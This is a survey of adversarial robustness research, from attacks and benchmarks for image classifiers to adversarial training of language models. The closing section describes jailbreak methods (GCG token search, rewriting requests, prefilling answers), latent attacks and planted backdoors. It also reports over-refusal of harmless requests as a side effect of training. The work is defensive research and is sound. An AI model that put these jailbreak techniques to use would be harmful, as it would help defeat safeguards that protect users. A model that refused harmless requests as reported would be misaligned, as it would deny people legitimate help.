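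The attack did not spoil all of the remaining tenth, because people also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter test for invalid images, counting an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, such as "dog" for a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

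Three people from one research team are too few for a precise estimate of human accuracy. They also labelled only images that had fooled this network. The 90.46% figure assumes they would have labelled all the others correctly, so it is an upper bound on their accuracy. The close match with the scaling law may therefore be partly luck. The basic finding is more secure, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to larger ImageNet photographs, designed to fool robust networks, also fooled people. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 evidently does not always preserve the content of a 32-pixel image.

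### Web-scale data and image-text models

Ordinary training on more data makes networks somewhat more resistant to changes not designed specifically to fool them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Many were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The alterations included coloured masks, blur and changes of artistic style. They had no limit ε and were made without access to the models' gradients.

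The share of correctly classified images that an alteration could make a model misclassify was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these simple trends do not separate the effects of data and model size. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data.

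Scale alone gives no protection against gradient attacks. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs, can classify photographs into categories given only as words. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, found that its accuracy fell to 0% under attack with ε = 4/255. Earlier defences, called TeCoA and FARE, fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on about 5.8 billion samples from a web-scale collection of images and captions. They named the resulting model ΔCLIP:

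| | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 76.6% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 0% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars, attacked | 0% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images), attacked | 0% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP's advantage is largest on images unlike those in ImageNet, which suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone overfits to it. The satellite images are an exception. ΔCLIP also has a larger image encoder than the fine-tuned models and takes larger input images, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the data.

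The robustness carries over to systems built on the encoder. LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about images, had 59.6% accuracy on attacked images from one question-answering test when it used ΔCLIP, and 31.3% when it used TeCoA. Adversarially training LLaVA itself raised the ΔCLIP version's accuracy to 64.9%. The same training failed completely when LLaVA started from ordinary CLIP.

Fine-tuning may need far less data if it changes less of the network. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of CLIP, one after another, with the corresponding parts of FARE. On one dataset, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing later layers added little, and on a dataset of flower photographs it reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

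Nie and colleagues therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly, and replaced part of the early processing with a fixed pattern learned from 2,000 images, compared with the 1.28 million FARE uses. Across 16 datasets, their method's robust accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than FARE's, and its clean accuracy 10.8 points higher. The method reduces the data needed to make an existing model robust, but it still depends on the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train CLIP.

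## How robust are the trained networks, and what does it cost them?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the main public leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Robust networks usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images. The average loss across four standard tests is between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, although the upper figure is probably too high. Robust networks are also much less robust to kinds of change they weren't trained on.

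### How a defence can look robust without being robust

FGSM training can cause gradient masking by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the network's errors in place. It describes three ways this happens and an attack for each.

Some defences leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each input number to the nearest 0.1 before classifying. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding step when running the network forwards but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. If this gradient indicates that lowering an input would raise the loss, the attacker can move it from 0.52 to 0.44, which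 lowers the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.4. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

Other defences add randomness, for example by transforming each image at random before classifying it. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

A third group of defences runs a long optimisation loop to clean up the input. Gradients computed back through so many steps tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid computing them by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

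Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

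The same work lists five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One-step attacks cause more errors than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the gradient cause more errors than attacks with it.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not cause more errors.

A defence can pass all five checks and still hide its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

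*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes recent work in which TRADES still masked gradients under some training settings. It also covers diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. The apparent robustness of this defense collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled its random process enough times.

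### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduces the chance of such mistakes because its four attacks work in different ways and have fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each defence.

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the point with the highest loss. The search therefore explores the whole perturbation set at first and later narrows to a small area.

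The second attack uses the same search but replaces the cross-entropy loss, which can hide its own gradient. Suppose a network gives three labels logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the answer unchanged, but the probability of the second label falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Standard single-precision arithmetic stores that as zero, and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio:

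DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the ratio is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and the multiplication doesn't change it. The ratio is positive only when the network's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to produce each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

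The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.8% under the best ordinary version of PGD and 54.0% under the self-adjusting search. Replacing cross-entropy with the new ratio in the self-adjusting search lowered it to 48.5%.

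Individual attacks can fail badly. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with three later defences, by Pang, Atzmon and Xiao and their respective collaborators, at ε of about 8/255:

| Network | Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | Self-adjusting PGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
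| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Atzmon's network has the scaling problem described above. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

AutoAttack was tested on 49 networks that always give the same answer for the same input. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the one exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

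Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. Stronger attacks exist, such as margin decomposition, which Talluri says outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. To keep the scores comparable, they accept only networks that meet three conditions:

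- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- The network does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an input.

These rules exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke. The rules may also exclude some defences that work, but Croce and colleagues judged reliable scores more important than openness. An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network for checking.

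AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, since an attack without gradients should not do better. Xiao's network prompted this rule. Running Square Attack on it with 30 random restarts instead of one cut its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

Researchers can submit results from attacks designed for a particular network, and RobustBench focuses on the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Even this is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

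Fully testing a network's robustness can take hours. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100 processor to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images with one large ImageNet network. They propose a quick score that measures how closely the gradient's spatial pattern follows the edges in an image. The score ranked pairs of models in the same order as attacks did about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could help choose which networks to test first, but it does not estimate how many images an attacker could make a network misclassify.

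### The current records

In July 2026, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) held first place on all four of the leaderboard's tracks for deliberate attacks. The method adds a filter after the activation functions of a network that has already had adversarial training. The filter removes small variations of each internal feature around its mean. For example, if a feature's mean is 2.0 and the filter's threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 2.5 passes unchanged. Small variations contribute little to clean accuracy, but they carry much of an attack's effect through the network.

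| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Swin-L, a large vision transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figure is not directly comparable with the others because its ε is half as large. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the filter improved on Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% by 1.6 points, so most of the record's robustness comes from very large-scale adversarial training. A filter that ignores small changes has a zero gradient wherever it ignores them, so the gradient-free part of AutoAttack is especially important for checking this result.

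These records are old for such an active field. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### A result without adversarial training

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher number for CIFAR-10 without using adversarial examples in training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, they built a network from artificial oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours towards a common direction. They suggest that this pull can correct a disturbance affecting only some of the units. They trained the network first to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another, and then on labelled images in the ordinary way.

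The network reached 76.6% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, with 86.8% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 50.4%. Training took about 1/358 of the computation Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network.

The evaluation used AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for networks whose output varies at random. It runs two attacks instead of four, both based on the self-adjusting PGD. Each gradient was averaged over 20 random draws. The network's oscillators start in random positions, so it does not meet RobustBench's second condition, and its score does not belong in the same ranking as MeanSparse's.

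A test by Habibi and colleagues also gives direct evidence that the score is too high. They created adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred them to their own network, whose accuracy fell to 70.6%. This attack had no access to the network's gradients but did more damage than one that used them, which is the second of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, below the MeanSparse figure. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce the 70.6% further.

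Other checks were more reassuring. Accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack, and PGD caused more errors as its number of steps increased. In ablation tests under AutoAttack-rand, the oscillators alone gave 65.0% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same prediction training got 0.2%. But the effect is fragile. Increasing each oscillator's dimension from two to four raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

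### How much clean accuracy do robust networks lose?

Publications on robust networks report clean accuracy but usually leave out what a similar network would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel estimated this difference for all 186 networks on RobustBench's four tracks. The closest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture:

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, all architecture matches | Mean loss, exact matches only | Mean loss against the best ordinary network |
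|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

Bunzel found matches for 184 networks, but 94 are approximate because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture. All the ImageNet matches are exact, compared with only ten of the 38 for CIFAR-100.

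The approximate matches seem to have inflated the CIFAR-100 figure. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 network, with 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its match. The match must therefore have 95.3% accuracy, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, and the leading network is less than 6 points below that. The average of 14.0 points over exact matches is a better guide than 17.5, although it covers only ten networks.

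Other features of the comparison make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. The ordinary ImageNet accuracies come from the original training recipes, and newer recipes achieve higher accuracy with the same architectures. About a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 were also trained on extra data.

Robust networks lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% to 77.4%.

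Robust networks have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust networks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities suggest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the logits after training removed much of the difference. Several robust networks were also worse at detecting images unlike anything in their training data. The effects on privacy were mixed, with some robust networks revealing more than an ordinary one about which images they had trained on and others revealing less.

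### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a simple artificial problem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, even with unlimited training examples.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The remaining d features are weak, and each equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

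Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time.

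A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Robustness here lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

A cleverer classifier would not avoid the problem. When an example has label +1 and a strong feature of +1, the attack makes its weak features look like those of label −1. The example then looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and a misleading strong feature, so no single answer is right for both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

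The argument depends on the attacker being able to make one class look like another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible for real images by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pair of training images from different classes. For CIFAR-10 it was about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031.

If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, their perturbation sets cannot overlap. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can then label every image in each perturbation set correctly, with no loss of clean accuracy, and that its output can change smoothly from one class to the next. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units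 during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

This reply shows that the artificial problem is a poor model of CIFAR-10's existing images. It does not show that anyone can find the perfect classifier from 50,000 examples, and Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that robustness can require far more examples. Bartoldson and colleagues' predicted plateau near 90% suggests that some errors under attack may also be unavoidable at ε = 8/255, but that does not explain why clean accuracy would have to fall. The shrinking losses in clean accuracy on RobustBench also fit Yang and colleagues' view better than a fixed trade-off.

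### Attacks outside the trained perturbation set

Training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other norms, as Athalye and colleagues noted when they found no masked gradients in PGD training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that different kinds of robustness can conflict, which complicates the remedy of training on several kinds of attack.

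They used almost the same artificial data as Tsipras and colleagues and added an attacker with an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes. With a limit of 2, this attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but doing so uses up the limit, so it can't also change the weak ones. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one.

When the attacker can choose between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, no classifier does better than guessing, although each attack on its own is easy to resist. If an example has label +1 and all its features point to +1, the ℓ1 attack makes the strong feature point to −1 and leaves the weak features pointing to +1. If an example has label −1 and all its features point to −1, the ℓ∞ attack leaves the strong feature pointing to −1 and makes the weak features point to +1. The two attacked examples look the same, so a classifier can be right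 about only one of them.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks, using either the attack that raised the loss most for each image or all the attacks together. Neither method produced a network as robust to each attack as one trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks gave only about 50% accuracy against the three combined, partly because of gradient masking. Each added attack increases the computation needed for training.

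Another approach replaces the pixel norms with a distance that better matches people's judgements of similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker make any change that keeps the image close to the original in the internal representation of a neural network. Training on these attacks gave more than twice the accuracy of the next best method against a combination of several attack types that the network had not seen.

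*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against many attacks at once, including shifts in colour. A perceptually trained network is among its top three for worst-case robustness, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 71.6%. The top three for average robustness include a network trained with TRADES on ℓ2 changes and a million artificial images.

Networks do much worse in the worst case than on average. The benchmark tests 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. According to Talluri, every network did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination. The choices included very strong attacks, so this result does not mean the networks are useless at the usual limits. Talluri's own tests found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading networks.

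Adversarial training helps more against accidental changes. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks, especially those trained on ℓ2 changes, tended to be more accurate than ordinary ones on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions.

### Certified training

Certified training aims to make a network's robustness provable. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the highest loss that an attack finds.

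The simplest bound tracks the range of every value the network computes. Suppose a network has one input, x = 0.5, and two hidden units that compute 2x and x. The score is the first unit minus the second, and a positive score is correct. With ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which proves that no allowed change to x can make the network's answer wrong.

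The bound is conservative because it is calculated as if the two units could vary independently. The true score is x, so its lowest value is 0.4. With ε = 0.2, the bound becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and the proof fails, even though the true score never drops below 0.3. These errors accumulate over many layers. Training can reduce them by favouring weights for which the bound is tight, but this restricts what the network can learn and lowers its accuracy.

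On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a network can be robust and lose little clean accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a network by Zhang and collaborators with 98.4% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only to 94.0%, so its true robust accuracy is between 93.3% and 94.0%. It was the most robust of the nine MNIST networks they tested, including those without a proof.

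On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the loss of clean accuracy is much larger. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need*, reached 35.1% proven robust accuracy with 52.4% clean accuracy. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is more than 40 points higher, but its 75.3% robust accuracy is not proven.

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee that works for larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives that answer with probability at least p, no change with ℓ2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the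 guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. That limit is small for such large images, and each prediction requires many runs of the network. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a probability estimated from random samples.

Proofs by computer can be wrong if the software that checks them has bugs. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

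## Does adversarial training work for language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to attack, but it does not make them reliably safe. On some small open models, methods from 2026 cut harmful answers under standard attacks to nearly zero, with little loss on tests of ordinary ability. But the trained models tend to refuse more harmless requests, and attackers who keep revising their attempts still sometimes succeed.

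### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can raise a pixel in an image by 1/255, but can't turn one token into another with such a small change. The gradient shows which way to move an embedding to raise the loss, but usually no token has the resulting embedding.

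The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the attacker may add 20 of them to a request, there are about 10^90 possible additions. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for this search, runs the model hundreds of thousands of times to produce one attack, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

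Small changes are also harder to define. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Many attacks on language models therefore have no equivalent of ε.

The attacker's goal is different too. Unlike an image, which has one correct label, a request can have many acceptable answers. The attacker usually tries to make a particular harmful answer more likely, rather than looking for any error. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it not to give.

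Measuring an attack's success requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful, and automatic graders disagree. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used two graders to score attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One attack succeeded 20.8% of the time according to the first grader and 94.9% according to the second. Success rates from different publications are therefore hard to compare.

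### Training on attack texts

The most direct design collects texts that fool the model and trains on them. In an early test, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a filter for a story-writing model. The filter was a classifier that had to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. It started with 166,210 labelled examples and went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

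1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those examples. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, had people label them, and added 12,514 to the training data.
3. Contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904 examples.

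Afterwards, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with injuries implied instead of described.

This improvement did not show up on ordinary test data, where the original and final classifiers each missed only two of 2,447 injuries. They missed so few because Ziegler and colleagues had set them to reject anything slightly suspicious. Each also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which did little damage because the story model could try again. A chat assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

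Software can generate the attacks instead of contractors. R2D2, a method by Mazeika and collaborators, trains a model on prompts with text that GCG has added. Xhonneux and colleagues call it the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. But even with shortcuts, R2D2 took 26 minutes to process one batch of training examples on their hardware.

They also found that an R2D2-trained model had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" because the harmful requests in its training data were also commands, but it answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely. The problem didn't show up on common benchmarks because they test models without chat formatting.

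### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings directly, an approach that *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) calls continuous adversarial training. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer and a harmful answer. For each batch, the trainer:

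1. Adds a change δ to the embedding of every token in the request. The ℓ2 size of each change may be at most ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.
2. Takes ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Holds δ fixed and updates the model to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. Trains on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

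The loss on a harmful request is −ln P(safe answer) + ln P(harmful answer), with both probabilities computed under the attack. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it while making everything else worse. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off below which further reductions barely count. They also tested a version called CAPO, which doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data because its loss keeps the model close to the original.

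An attack on the embeddings took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a batch took 3.2 seconds. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, but training on them also protected at least partly against attacks made of words. On the Zephyr model, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. The same attack still often succeeded against two of the other models trained on embedding attacks. Fine-tuning one model with CAPO but without the attacks did not make it more robust.

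A Phi-3-Mini model trained with CAPO did best, resisting all three main attacks every time. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, so these results are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. Stronger training also reduced scores on knowledge tests.

MixAT, a later method, combines the first two designs. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), it adds some text attacks to embedding training and has a similar running time.

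### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training attacks the network's hidden layers instead of its input. The idea is that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which text would trigger it.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. Their objective is the usual min-max problem, with δ added to the activations f(x) instead of the input x:

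min over θ of the sum of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

PGD solves the inner problem as it does for images. The attack on Llama 2 perturbed activations at the fourth of its 32 layers. Some activations inside the limit could not come from any real input, so the model may also learn to resist attacks that no text could carry out.

The gains on text were small and uneven. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, latent training improved the overall balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness to human-written attacks by about 1% more than embedding training did. Casper and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give a set response to a trigger phrase. Latent training removed them better than embedding training on one dataset but worse on another. With some settings, both methods strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

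Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a specific harmful answer to aim for:

- The attack minimises: −ln P(harmful answer) − ln(1 − P(safe answer))
- The model minimises: −ln P(safe answer) − ln(1 − P(harmful answer)) + loss on ordinary requests

Suppose the safe answer has a probability of 0.7 and the harmful one 0.1. If the attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the attack's loss falls from 3.51 to 1.05, while the model's loss on the harmful request rises from 0.46 to 1.90. Training then changes the parameters to reduce the model's loss with the perturbation still in place.

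The attack altered activations at four evenly spaced layers, only at the request's token positions. Each layer had its own ℓ2 limit, which the researchers chose by trying several values. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the method that takes 16 PGD steps within an ℓ2 limit of 6, then updates the model four times.

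For Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training under both embedding and latent attacks:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of rewriting by a second model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
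| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Llama 2, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and was more robust on average. Sheshadri and colleagues still manually found prompts that bypassed the Llama 3 version's defenses.

Latent training also helped remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five models, even when the trainer did not know the trigger. It was less successful at erasing knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity material, then retrained them on two examples of it, up to 20 times. The retraining recovered an average of 60% of the lost performance with latent training and 75% without it, which means much of the knowledge was still there.

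### Attacking without a target answer

An attack that always aims for a fixed harmful answer may expose the model to only one kind of failure. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore search for many different perturbations at once, without specifying an answer.

The attack adds each of a set of directions to the activations of an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the shifts, which grows when the shifts are large and when they differ in direction. For example, two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions while keeping its answers to harmless requests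 close to its original answers.

The table shows the average harmfulness score over seven attacks for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lower scores are safer. "Targeted" is Sheshadri and colleagues' method.

| Model and training | Harmfulness under attack | Harmless but sensitive requests refused | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5, targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
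| Qwen2.5, target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3, original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3, targeted | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3, target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral, original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Mistral, targeted | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral, target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

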